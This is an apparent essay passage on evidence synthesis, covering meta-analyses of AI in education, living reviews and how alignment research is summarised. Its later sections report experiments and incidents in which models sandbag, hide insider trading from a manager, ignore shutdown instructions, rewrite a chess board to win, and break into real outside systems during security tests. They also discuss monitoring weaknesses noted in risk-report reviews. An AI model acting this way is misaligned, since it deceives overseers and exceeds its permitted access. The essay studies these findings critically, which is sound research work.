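Umbrella reviewers can do much more if they reanalyse the results of the individual studies inside the reviews. Research on AI in education shows why this is worth the effort. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reported that all 39 meta-analyses on the subject had found substantial benefits. An umbrella reviewer who only tabulated their conclusions would have reported unanimous agreement.

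Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana, audited 14 of the 39, which other authors had cited more than 3,000 times. He found impossible statistics and references to papers that do not exist. Many of the underlying studies did not measure the effect of AI on learning at all. In one, nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions. Another reported that students who chatted with an AI system felt less anxious.

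O'Neill also found that two-thirds of the calls for papers on AI in education had specifically invited research on its benefits, which would discourage researchers from submitting null results. None of the 14 teams had assessed publication bias adequately, according to passages of the audit quoted by Ben Williamson in NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*. Since that is a critical item in AMSTAR 2, none of the 14 reviews could be rated above "low". Such a rating is a reason for schools not to rely on these reviews, but it doesn't measure how much AI affects learning.

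#### The correction

Bartoš and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, tried to estimate that effect from 1,840 individual results in 67 meta-analyses, rather than by averaging the 67 published averages. In a post about a similar study of exercise and mental ability, Bartoš explains that a team that combines only the averages cannot adjust for publication bias or measure how much the studies differ. If 67 teams each average the same one-sided set of published studies, their answers will agree with one another but will all be too high.

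The statistician František Bartoš helped develop robust Bayesian meta-analysis, and the paper's "model-averaged" estimates are the kind this method produces. The method combines several ways of correcting for missing studies. Some of its models, called selection models, estimate how much less likely a study was to be published if its result was not statistically significant. If a literature contains 80 significant results and 10 others, and the model estimates that the others were one-eighth as likely to be published, each of the 10 counts as eight and the average effect falls.

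Other models use the pattern that a funnel plot shows. If small, imprecise studies report larger effects than big ones, the analyst can draw a line through the results and extend it to a standard error of zero, which estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. The three invented studies in the worked meta-analysis of a warning against cheating give this line:

effect = −0.15 + 2.67 × standard error

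The corrected effect is −0.15, compared with a plain fixed-effect average of 0.19. A common variant uses the squared standard error instead and gives 0.07. Three studies are far too few for either calculation, but the example shows how much the result can depend on the choice of correction.

Robust Bayesian meta-analysis therefore runs many models and averages their estimates, giving more weight to models that fit the data better. Some of the models assume that the average effect is exactly zero. *Robust Bayesian Multilevel Meta-Analysis* extends the method to studies that report several results each, which is useful when 1,840 results come from a smaller number of studies.

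#### What remained of the effect

After the correction, the average effect fell from about 0.6 standard deviations to 0.196. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true average with 95 percent probability if the models are right, ran from 0.000 to 0.323. An effect of 0.196 would move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, while an effect of 0.6 would move the same student to roughly the 72nd.

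The variation between studies matters more than the average. The prediction interval ran from −1.521 to 1.908, so the next study could plausibly find that AI moves a typical student anywhere from the bottom 7 percent to the top 3 percent. If the true effects followed a bell curve of that width, about four in ten would be negative. Bartoš and colleagues found no consistent benefit for any type of use or student, and no substantial difference between studies from before and after 2023, when much more capable chatbots came into use. Newer tools may be no better for learning, or the studies may be too inconsistent for an improvement to show.

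Barshay also quotes Beth Tipton, a meta-analysis specialist at Northwestern University, who thinks a single meta-analysis of every use of AI in education is a crazy idea. Tipton compares it to asking whether maths education works, when the answer depends on how people teach it. On this view, 0.196 averages things that do not belong together, and a better correction would not make it useful to a teacher. Bartoš and colleagues come close to agreeing, since they conclude that the evidence cannot support recommendations for policy or practice.

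#### Could the correction be too strong?

The Replication Index blog post *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* criticises robust Bayesian meta-analysis in general and does not discuss the paper on AI and learning. It reports 100 simulations of studies with a true average effect of 0.20 and large differences between them, with every negative result deleted to imitate a biased literature. The method's average estimate was 0.065, and in 31 simulations it found moderate evidence that the average effect was exactly zero.

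The blogger attributes this to the method pulling estimates towards zero twice. The models that allow an effect start from the assumption that it is probably small, and the method then averages them with models that fix it at zero. The interval reported for AI and learning begins at exactly 0.000, which suggests that some of the zero-effect models received weight there too. The true average could therefore be higher than 0.196. But the simulation covers only one kind of bias, and nobody has shown that this bias resembles the bias in education research.

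The estimate of 0.196 may also be too high, because correcting for missing studies does not remove bias from the included ones. For example, if students with AI also had three extra hours of teaching a week, the study would overstate the effect of AI even if every comparable study had been published. An analyst would have to exclude such comparisons one by one. O'Neill has begun a new meta-analysis that relies on well-designed experiments, and its early results are much less favourable to AI than the published reviews. However, *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a living meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics teaching, found weak evidence against publication bias in the studies it included.

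#### Replies from the original authors

The researchers who wrote the 67 meta-analyses do not appear to have published a reply. The most widely publicised dispute concerns an earlier paper by Wang and Fan, who combined 51 studies of ChatGPT and reported a large effect of 0.867 on learning performance. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* reanalysed their data and found no evidence of a benefit after correcting for publication bias. Two Norwegian researchers also complained to the journal.

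Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports that Springer Nature retracted the paper in April 2026, nearly a year after it appeared. Other researchers had by then cited it hundreds of times. According to TechSpot, the publisher said the authors had not responded to its correspondence about the retraction. An umbrella reviewer who searched during that year would have found a recent meta-analysis of 51 studies in a Springer Nature journal, and might have selected it under a rule of preferring the largest meta-analysis. With a year or more between search and publication, umbrella reviewers need to check every included review for a retraction just before publishing.

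## Living reviews: updating a review as studies appear

Umbrella reviewers can check for retractions and new studies just before publishing, but their review soon starts to go out of date again. In a living review, the reviewers keep searching after publication and release new versions as studies appear. Julian Elliott and colleagues, who developed the idea in medicine, defined a living systematic review as one that is "continually updated, incorporating relevant new evidence as it becomes available". Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, quote this definition and give three conditions for starting one: the question should matter to decision-makers, the existing evidence should be uncertain, and new studies should be appearing quickly.

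Many questions fail at least one of the three conditions for a living review. In 2001 a Cochrane review compared two formulas for the salt solution for children with diarrhoea. The World Health Organization then recommended the better one worldwide, and Garner, Hopewell and colleagues (2016), in *When and how to update systematic reviews*, regard the question as closed. Reward hacking meets all three conditions, because developers have to deal with it in every new model, researchers report very different rates, and new experiments keep appearing.

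### Running a living review

Heron and colleagues illustrate the steps with their own living review, which asked what share of people infected with covid-19 never develop symptoms. They wrote a program that searched a database of covid-19 papers and delivered 100 to 200 new records a week. At the review's five search dates, from March 2020 to July 2021, there were 89, 230, 688, 4,213 and 3,018 records to screen. The core team of seven could not keep up, so from April 2021 it recruited 20 volunteers, who each agreed to work at least three hours a month.

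At each update, the team also checked whether any preprint it had already included had since come out in a journal, and extracted the results again if they had changed. Without this check, a team can count the same study twice or keep figures that the authors have corrected. In AI research, where so much work appears first as a preprint, this check would take up a good part of every update.

The protocol changed too, and the team published seven versions of it. At first the reviewers accepted studies from any setting because there were so few. Later they dropped small studies of single families and studies of hospital patients, who were more likely to have symptoms. A team can narrow its question without a new search, because the old search already covers everything that remains. But a team that began with warnings to coding agents and later wanted to cover all AI agents would have to search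 the older literature again.

Readers also need to know which version they have. The BMJ keeps the same permanent identifier for all versions of a living review and adds a note giving the update number. The publisher PLOS gives a major update a new identifier and posts minor updates as comments on the earlier article. At PLOS, someone who follows an old citation can easily end up with an old version.

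The last step is retirement, when the authors stop updating the review. Heron and colleagues planned to stop once their estimates were stable or the question no longer mattered. Other covid-19 teams chose their final month in advance, and the BMJ allows two years before editors and authors decide whether to continue. Reviewers of AI research will often have reason to stop because nobody uses the systems any more. In a Cochrane review of amalgam fillings, Garner and colleagues similarly think an update is unlikely because dentists use less amalgam than they did.

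### When to publish a new version

A team can publish new versions on fixed dates or wait until new evidence would change the conclusion. According to Garner and colleagues, Cochrane first aimed to update each review whenever new evidence appeared, then every two years, and finally according to need and priority. By then it had published more than 6,000 reviews and could not keep them all current.

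Garner and colleagues drew up a checklist for deciding whether a given review is worth updating. The first step is to ask whether the question is still current, whether people use the review, and whether the original team did it well. If the methods were poor, the advice is to start again with a new protocol. The next step is to look for new studies, new methods and new information about the studies already included, such as a retraction. The team then judges whether any of this would change the findings or the review's credibility enough to justify the work.

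Credibility is on the list because a review can become hard to defend even when its answer is still right. A trial of deworming in two million children confirmed a Cochrane review's conclusion that the treatment did not reduce deaths. The reviewers updated anyway, because few people would trust a review that left out a trial of that size. In another case, doctors thought the evidence on steroids for premature labour was so clear that no more trials were needed. A team that had stopped searching would have missed a large 2015 trial, which found that promoting the treatment in poorer countries increased deaths among newborns.

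Statisticians have developed tools to predict whether new studies will overturn a review's conclusion. The Ottawa method uses the three largest and three most recent trials in the old review to run a quick search for newer ones, then checks for signals such as a large change in the effect. Garner and colleagues note that outside researchers have done little to validate these tools. They conclude that "mechanical rules appear unworkable" and leave the decision about updating to judgement.

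Most living reviewers now use both a schedule and some judgement to decide when to update. One example is the Cochrane review *Interventions for myopia control in children* (Lawrenson, Shah and colleagues, 2023), which combined 64 trials involving 11,617 children to compare treatments that slow the worsening of short sight. *Efficacy, safety and policy implications of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 protocol, provides for updates after certain events as well as on scheduled dates.

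| Living review | When the team searches | When it publishes a new version |
|---|---|---|
| Short sight in children (Lawrenson and colleagues) | Every six months | When new evidence would change the findings or the review's credibility |
| TAAR1 drugs for psychosis (Siafis and colleagues) | Checks for new evidence every three months | When new evidence is likely to make a substantial difference |
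| Alzheimer's drugs | Every six months, and after a major approval or pivotal trial | After a search that finds new eligible evidence |
| Generative AI in mathematics teaching (*LLAMA LIMA*) | Every two months | The month after each search |

Publishing a new version only when the conclusion changes saves work. Siafis and colleagues say that when nothing important has changed, they will spend the time on other living reviews in the same programme. But new versions then come out just when the latest results are surprising, and surprising results are more likely than others to be partly luck. Readers would see the estimate jump at each version and might never see it drift back. A team that publishes on fixed dates also publishes the versions in which little has changed. The Alzheimer's protocol, which has drug approval as one of its triggers for an update, could be a good model for alignment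 researchers, who could add the release of a frontier model to their own triggers.

A team that searches for new studies every six months can still be a year behind if it publishes through a slow journal. Lawrenson and colleagues ran their main search in February 2022 and published in February 2023. Their earlier Cochrane review on the same subject appeared in January 2020 and covered evidence only to the end of 2018.

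### The problem of looking repeatedly

Every new version gives the team another chance to be misled by luck. Suppose a warning against cheating has no effect. A single test at the usual threshold, about two standard errors from zero, will wrongly find an effect 5 percent of the time. If the team tests again after each equal batch of new data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8 percent after two tests, 14 percent after five and 19 percent after ten. The second test adds less than 5 percentage points because it reuses the first batch of data. But the chance keeps rising, and a team that never stopped testing would be certain to find an "effect" eventually.

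#### Sequential boundaries

One answer is to demand stronger evidence at the start, when there is little data. Statisticians who monitor clinical trials do this with sequential boundaries, which are thresholds that change as data accumulate. In the version named after O'Brien and Fleming, the threshold is roughly:

threshold = 2 / √(share of the expected data collected so far)

Suppose studies A, B and C from the worked meta-analysis of the warning (effects of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10) appeared in that order. A living review team updates its average after each one, treating all three as estimates of the same true effect.

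| Studies so far | Average effect | Standard errors from zero | Threshold if these three are all the data expected | Threshold if twice as much data is expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 10.5 |
| A and B | 0.36 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| A, B and C | 0.19 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

With the usual threshold of two, the team would have announced an effect at every version, including the first, when its estimate was three times as high as the later one. With boundaries set for three studies, it would have waited until the third, and with boundaries set for twice as much data, it would not yet have announced an effect. The right threshold therefore depends on how much evidence the team expects in the end, and in a living review nobody knows how much there will be.

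*Methods of conduct and reporting of living systematic reviews* (Khamis, Kahale and colleagues, 2019) lists methods that a review team might use. One is trial sequential analysis, which treats a meta-analysis as a single growing trial and uses boundaries like these. Another is based on the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far a running total of pure noise can stray from zero, and so does not require a planned end.

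#### Bayesian updating

The other answer is to use a Bayesian analysis, which changes what the numbers mean. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which effects are plausible before seeing any data, and updates it with each new study. The result is the same whether the analyst looks at the data once or a hundred times along the way.

If the analyst's prior for the warning is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2, the estimate is 0.18 after study A, 0.25 after study B and 0.17 after study C. The 95 percent interval is −0.14 to 0.51 after study A and 0.02 to 0.31 after study C. Because of the prior, the team did not take study A at face value.

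That protection comes from the prior, not from the Bayesian method itself. With a very wide prior, the Bayesian interval is almost identical to an ordinary confidence interval, so a team that announced a finding whenever the interval excluded zero would raise false alarms about as often as a team using ordinary intervals. Bayesians can reply that the false-alarm rate is the wrong standard, since the effect is rarely exactly zero. But a developer deciding whether to rely on a warning would probably still want to know the rate.

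Many review teams do not adjust for repeated analyses. Lawrenson and colleagues planned no sequential methods, and under the Alzheimer's protocol researchers repeat the same analysis at each update. Heron and colleagues offer the partial defence that people rarely base a decision on statistical significance alone. This is fair if readers look at the effect size and its interval, but less so if a headline changes from "no evidence" to "works" when a result crosses the significance threshold.

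In their own review, the studies disagreed more with each update, and Heron and colleagues could not explain most of the differences. In the fifth and sixth versions, they stopped giving an average and reported the spread of results with a prediction interval, even though the review had 146 studies by then. A living review of AI systems could easily have the same problem, because each update adds studies of different models.

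### What happened to 97 living reviews

The covid-19 pandemic severely tested living reviews. Researchers had published more than 314,000 papers and preprints on the disease by the end of February 2022. In November 2022, Heron and colleagues searched a World Health Organization database for titles containing "living systematic review" and found 97 reviews of covid-19. Of these, 84 had a published protocol, but only 34 had been updated.

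| First published | Reviews | Updated at least once |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2020 | 9 | 7 |
| July to December 2020 | 28 | 15 |
| January to June 2021 | 22 | 7 |
| July to December 2021 | 15 | 6 |
| January to June 2022 | 18 | 3 |
| July to November 2022 | 5 | 2 |

The last column adds up to 40, not 34, so at least one of the published figures is wrong. Depending on which is right, between 35 and 41 percent of the reviews had an update. Some of the newer reviews had had little time for one, but only 7 of the 22 reviews from the first half of 2021 had a second version after at least 16 months.

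Heron and colleagues suggest that the workload stopped the others. They did not ask the review teams, so this is a guess, although their own experience supports it. Duplicated effort probably made the problem worse, since four teams were reviewing the accuracy of rapid tests and four the effectiveness of vaccines, when they might have shared the work. The count leaves out reviews that existed only on websites, which may have been easier to keep current.

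None of the authors clearly stated that their review had ended. A reader who found one of them in late 2022 would have seen "living" in the title and had no way of knowing that work had stopped. Khamis and colleagues, who planned to follow living reviews over time, count a review as no longer living if its authors say so or if they have published nothing for three times the planned update interval. A review with a two-month schedule would therefore lose its status after six months without a publication.

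Akl, Khabsa and colleagues (2024) later set a reporting standard for living reviews in *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*. They ask authors to state their plan for retiring the review, or to say that they have none, and to give the reason when they retire it. The explanation lists four possible triggers: the evidence has become conclusive, the people who use the review have lost interest, nobody expects new studies, or the money and staff have run out. A team can comply by saying that it has no plan, so the standard will not keep a review going, but it does make a lack of updates easier to interpret.

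### LLAMA LIMA: a living meta-analysis of AI teaching

In January 2026, four researchers led by Anselm Strohmaier published the first version of LLAMA LIMA, a living meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics teaching. It includes experiments that compare learners who used generative AI, or whose teachers used it, with a group that did not. It reports effects in standard deviations of mathematics test scores.

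The versions so far show how much an early estimate can move. The table gives five of the six.

| Version | Studies | Pooled effect | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (January 2026) | 15 | 0.31 | |
| 2 (March 2026) | 21 | 0.42 | 0.13 to 0.72 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.40 | 0.14 to 0.67 |
| 5 | 34 | 0.57 | 0.36 to 0.79 |
| 6 (November 2026) | 37 | 0.52 | 0.32 to 0.72 |

A teacher who read only the first version of *LLAMA LIMA* would have thought the benefit much smaller than the current estimate suggests. In the abstract of the second version, the team attributed the wide interval to the small number of studies, and the third version's interval is only slightly narrower. All the later estimates fall within both intervals, so the early versions were imprecise but not wrong.

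Repeated testing does not explain the result, because the sixth estimate is about five standard errors from zero, far beyond any sensible significance boundary. The team's Bayesian updating gives almost no protection against false alarms, since its prior is very wide (a standard deviation of 1).

The team searched on 1 October 2026 and posted the sixth version eight weeks later, on 26 November, compared with almost eleven months for Hagendorff's journal article. The update was faster partly because the team published it on a preprint server and partly because there were only five new studies in the latest round.

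#### Correcting the record

The team also removed two of the fifth version's studies from the sixth. In one, the team had misjudged how the comparison group used AI. The other reported data from another research group's paper without saying so. The team learned of this from a tip and wrote to both research groups before removing the study.

In an ordinary review, both studies would have stayed in the published average, perhaps with a little-read correction notice. The team also reports what it changed in each version, so readers can see that its rule about AI in comparison groups has become stricter. The drawback is that the team changes its rules after seeing the data. For the sixth version, it added four moderators (study features that might explain why effects differ) and replaced the length of the teaching period with the total hours of teaching.

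*LLAMA LIMA* tests 13 moderators at each version, so some will look important for a while by chance. The abstract of the fifth version reported moderate evidence that newer AI technology had larger effects. By the sixth version, the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data favour including a moderator, had fallen to 1.7, where 1 means no preference. The evidence was now inconclusive, so any school that had bought newer software because of the fifth version had acted too soon.

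#### Should the generations be pooled?

The 37 studies used technology from 2021 to 2026, but 28 used technology from 2024 or earlier and only one used any from 2026. Although the review is up to date with the literature, it lags behind the tools because updating it every two months does not shorten the time experimenters take to run and publish a study.

Pooling also makes the average slow to reflect changes in the technology. Suppose the true effect was 0.3 with older models and is 0.8 with a new one. If 30 equally weighted studies tested the older models and five tested the new one, the pooled effect would be about 0.37. Ten more studies of the new model would raise it only to 0.47. A school deciding whether to buy the new tool would get a figure that is accurate for neither the older models nor the new one.

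The best argument for pooling is that the model may matter less than how a teacher uses it. The effect was 0.68 when AI supplemented ordinary teaching, 0.09 when it replaced the teacher, and 0.21 when neither group had a teacher. The evidence that the teacher's role matters is strong, with a Bayes factor of 61. If the quality of teaching explains most of the difference, a study from 2023 can still be informative about a lesson in 2026.

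It is unclear from the figures by year whether newer models produce larger effects. The estimated effect rose from 0.42 for technology from 2022 to 0.52 for 2023, fell for 2024, and was 0.74 for 2025. But by a count from the team's list of studies, five of the nine with technology from 2025 or 2026 involved primary pupils, compared with seven of the other 28, and effects were much larger in primary schools (0.83) than in secondary schools (0.33). The team tests each feature separately and acknowledges that it cannot separate the effects of features that occur together. The apparent gain from newer models could therefore be due to the pupils' age, or the apparent effect of age could be due to newer models.

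The pooled figure therefore indicates whether such lessons have helped on average so far, but it is a poor forecast for any particular tool. Applying the usual formula to the team's estimates gives a prediction interval of roughly −0.4 to 1.4, so the next study could well find that AI does harm. For the same reason, an alignment team that kept a living average of cheating rates should expect the average to lag behind the newest models.

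#### The large studies

Study size is another reason for caution. Only five studies had more than 200 participants, but they account for 57 percent of the participants in the meta-analysis. Their effects were 0.00, 0.03, 0.15, 0.34 and 0.46, all below the pooled 0.52. The largest effect in the meta-analysis, 1.87, came from a study of 29 preschool children.

Publication bias would produce this pattern. The robust Bayesian analysis gave weak evidence against such bias, but its corrected effect was 0.50, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.72, much wider than the headline interval. The pattern could also arise without bias, because three of the five large studies used AI without a teacher, and such studies tend to find small effects.

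The search rules make the question harder to answer. The team accepts only studies in English that have passed or are undergoing peer review, and leaves out theses and unpublished reports, which are more likely to contain disappointing results. Other researchers have found much smaller effects after correcting for publication bias, including one of 0.076 in a 2026 meta-analysis of science, technology and mathematics teaching that the team cites. As the team suggests, the difference may come from the subject or from the stricter rules for inclusion, but a sixth large study would help more here than another ten small ones.

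### Lists, databases and surveys

Some projects keep up with a field by extending a list instead of revising a conclusion. Matthew Feickert and Benjamin Nachman began one in 2021 for machine learning in particle physics. Their list, which they call a living review, sorts papers without appraising them or averaging their results. A maintainer can add a paper in minutes because nothing else in the list depends on it, but readers have to judge the papers for themselves.

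The MIT AI Risk Repository also summarises each framework of AI risks that it adds. These summaries can be wrong or out of date. The entry on Hagendorff's scoping review, dated 25 September 2024, introduces it under the title of a different paper, about ethical AI at the United Nations. It cites the February 2024 preprint, although the journal article was already eight days old. It mentions that Hagendorff evaluated the literature's disproportionate focus on risks, but omits the journal article's warning that his search terms might have produced that focus. Readers who cite the entry instead of the review can repeat these errors, and adding more entries to the database will not correct them.

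Academic authors have little reason to do even this much. For *Toward Living Narrative Reviews*, Fok, Siu and Weld (2025) interviewed 11 researchers who had published surveys of computing literature between 2022 and 2024. They had invited 128, so the 11 may care more about their surveys than most authors do, but they still thought keeping a survey continuously up to date was unmanageable.

The interviewees complained mainly about credit. Universities reward the original publication, regardless of how often it is later cited, and give almost no credit for updating it. One interviewee described adding new papers before publication as "moving the goalposts". Several had updated their surveys only because, after a year's delay, peer reviewers had demanded it or might do so.

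Adding one paper can also require changes elsewhere in a survey. Fok and colleagues distinguish updates to the evidence, to the structure of the survey and to its interpretation. Adding a paper to a table might change the counts in the text, then a chart, then a conclusion. If the paper fits none of the existing categories, the author may have to create a new one and reread every earlier paper to see which belong in it. Several interviewees said that large language models would require this kind of change, and some were thinking of reorganising their surveys into work from before and after these models.

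Successors would struggle to take over, because the original team had not written down many of its decisions. One researcher had removed papers that he suspected of describing the same prototype twice, and called this "more like art than an algorithm". A systematic reviewer would have written the rule into a protocol that a new team could apply. Interviewees thought AI tools could help with searching and recalculating, but were reluctant to hand over the interpretation.

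Fok and colleagues also cite the US government's summary of climate science, which federal law requires it to update every four years. The latest edition took more than 500 authors.

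## How alignment findings are summarised now, and where selection enters

In AI safety, the nearest equivalent to the US climate summary is the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments commissioned it after a summit in Britain in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the hundred or so experts who write it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. In between, the team published two short updates, one on what AI systems can do and one on safeguards. The writers choose which topics to update, whereas a living review repeats its search for each new version.

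### Who chooses the evidence

Most other summaries of alignment research come from people with less time and fewer colleagues. Narrative surveys cover studies chosen and discussed without a fixed search or rules for appraisal. On forums such as LessWrong, volunteers publish yearly overviews that sort recent work by research agenda. When developers release a new model, they publish a system card describing their own tests of it.

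Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues from its evidence that the danger from its models is low. In the first, a pilot titled *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight claims, one of which is that Anthropic's models probably can't do much harm unnoticed.

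| Form | Who chooses the evidence | What readers are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative survey | The authors | Work the authors don't know or don't rate |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Invited experts | Evidence that developers keep private |
| Yearly forum overview | Volunteers, mostly from the forum's own community | Work by people outside that community |
| System card | The model's developer | Tests that the developer did not run or report |
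| Risk report | The developer, sometimes with an outside reviewer | Evidence that the developer removes before publication |

The people in the second column work with evidence that others have already filtered. Researchers decide which experiments to run, and they or their employers decide which results to publish.

### Which experiments researchers run

Researchers who worry about a particular failure naturally design experiments that can produce it. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this has weakened research on scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals that people did not intend.

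They draw a comparison with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers repeated such stories without asking how often an apt combination would turn up by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

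Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in work on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing hypotheses and controls, weak theory, and exaggerated interpretation. One experiment concerns sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and in the control condition they told it to answer correctly. The model complied both times, so the result fits the more mundane hypothesis that models follow instructions.

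In other experiments, the story may cause more alarm than the behaviour. For example, a researcher might tell a model to solve as many problems as possible and also to shut itself down, and find that it sometimes keeps working. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to telling a model to recommend dessert A while informing it that dessert B is better. Nobody would worry if the model switched between desserts, so an experimenter should check whether its inconsistent response to the shutdown instruction is any different.

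A broad definition can also inflate a count. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74 percent of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the definition of a "hack" also covered unexpected moves, which could simply be bad ones.

Researchers who study scheming have some good answers to this. In one of the criticised experiments, a model traded on inside information and then hid this from its manager. The researchers who ran it had already called their result an existence proof and declined to estimate how often the behaviour would happen. This is a legitimate use of a single case, because one clear instance refutes the claim that a model never deceives its users, and claims of this kind are often at issue in safety research. Navaie (2026) makes a related point in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety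 and Alignment Research*, arguing that if a system passes 99.9 percent of tests, the 0.1 percent it fails are more informative.

The desserts comparison is a good test of why a model wavers, but an agent that ignores a shutdown command is a problem whatever the reason. Developers and users routinely give agents goals through prompts, so it matters if an agent pursues a prompted goal by harmful means, even if it is only following instructions.

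Some researchers have since met the demand for controls, as Vaid did in the experiments on cheating. Those experiments tested open rule-breaking, though, and covert goals are harder to test with controls. Summerfield and colleagues note that not every criticism applies to every paper, and they praise the field for releasing its code and data. Their critique is strongest against claims about how often models scheme and claims that models intend to, and weakest against the claim that some models can behave deceptively in some conditions.

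### Which results reach the public

Nobody knows how many alignment experiments go unpublished. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that AI researchers seldom publish negative results because these earn few citations and take time to write up, and that AI conferences and journals do not require authors to register experiments in advance. They do not measure the resulting bias, whereas research on AI and learning has included corrections for publication bias. The direction of any bias in alignment research is also unclear. An academic may find it easier to publish an experiment in which a model deceives someone, while a developer may prefer to publicise one in which it doesn't.

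Developers can withhold evidence and have a motive to do so. METR, which ran the trial with programmers described earlier, also reviews developers' risk reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of Anthropic's August report for METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July 2026. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

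Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anyone who summarised only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, however carefully they read it.

Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed only wording and other small points after the company commented. The published review is plainly critical, so Anthropic did not use the veto to stop criticism here. But a veto can leave no trace. If developers blocked two of five reviews, readers would see three and could not know that the others existed.

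METR worked under different terms in November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) deals with how much AI speeds up the company's research, not with misalignment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. This time METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much like the list of excluded studies in a systematic review, the table shows readers what the conclusion rests on, though they still can't check it.

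Outside reviewers can also change what a developer publishes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and expected it to revise the public text. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a more direct effect. Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests in which they had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent and reported three incidents in July. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

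Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude read those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, which is reassuring about the final count. But the company's first count was a quarter too low. Anyone who summarised the July announcement would have repeated the error, and could not have found it by checking published sources more carefully.

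### Which work a summary admits

Summarisers most often use peer review to decide which public results to include. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, applied this test to the whole field. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, which index mostly peer-reviewed work, for papers that combined a term for AI, one of "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as training or deployment. They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following references from 11 influential papers, some of them preprints, and kept 383 in total.

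The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers in data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether an AI system would let people correct it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a broad field with roots in ordinary engineering, and that people should not equate it with preventing human extinction.

The review is good evidence that a lot of such engineering work exists, but poor evidence about proportions. A search for "robust" will find papers on noisy data, because "robust to noise" is the standard phrase, while a paper on deceptive models may contain none of the three search terms. The review also left out nearly all preprints, as well as forums, where much of the discussion about extinction takes place. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both omissions. They are less careful about bias in their own labelling, which they argue is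 minimal because they labelled as many as 383 papers. A large sample reduces random error, but it does not correct a bias that the labellers apply consistently.

Their search closed on 1 November 2023, so the review covers almost nothing on frontier models from the two years before this section's other sources appeared. A later search limited to peer-reviewed work would still have left out entire topics. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examined work on safety cases for frontier AI, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They list 13 documents on alignment safety cases and state that no cited work on the subject had been through formal peer review, probably because the field moves so fast. They describe the list as illustrative, and two of the documents are company policies, which nobody would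 expect a journal to review, but a peer-review rule would exclude the other 11, all of them papers.

Summerfield and colleagues likewise report that, as far as they could tell, none of the main experimental papers on scheming they discussed had passed formal peer review by July 2025. A reviewer who accepted only peer-reviewed papers would have concluded that there was no evidence on scheming, which is a worse answer than "there is some evidence, and much of it is weak".

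Including everything also has a drawback. The *International AI Safety Report* accepts work without peer review if it meets general standards, such as clearly described methods. According to Feakins and colleagues, it took its definition of a safety case from two of the papers on the list. It also cited a suggestion in one of them that regulators should look at "risk cases", which set out the dangers of a system, alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence, among others, had already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. A peer reviewer from safety engineering would probably have raised these objections before the suggestion reached a report that governments read.

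The 11 papers are also not fully independent. Marie Buhl or Joshua Clymer, who each led one of the two papers behind the definition, co-wrote eight of them, so broad agreement among the papers is not agreement among 11 separate teams. Peer review would not solve this, and it also did not stop a journal from publishing the ChatGPT meta-analysis that Springer Nature later retracted. Anyone who includes unreviewed papers has to do some of the reviewing, including checking who wrote what.

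### Which results get repeated

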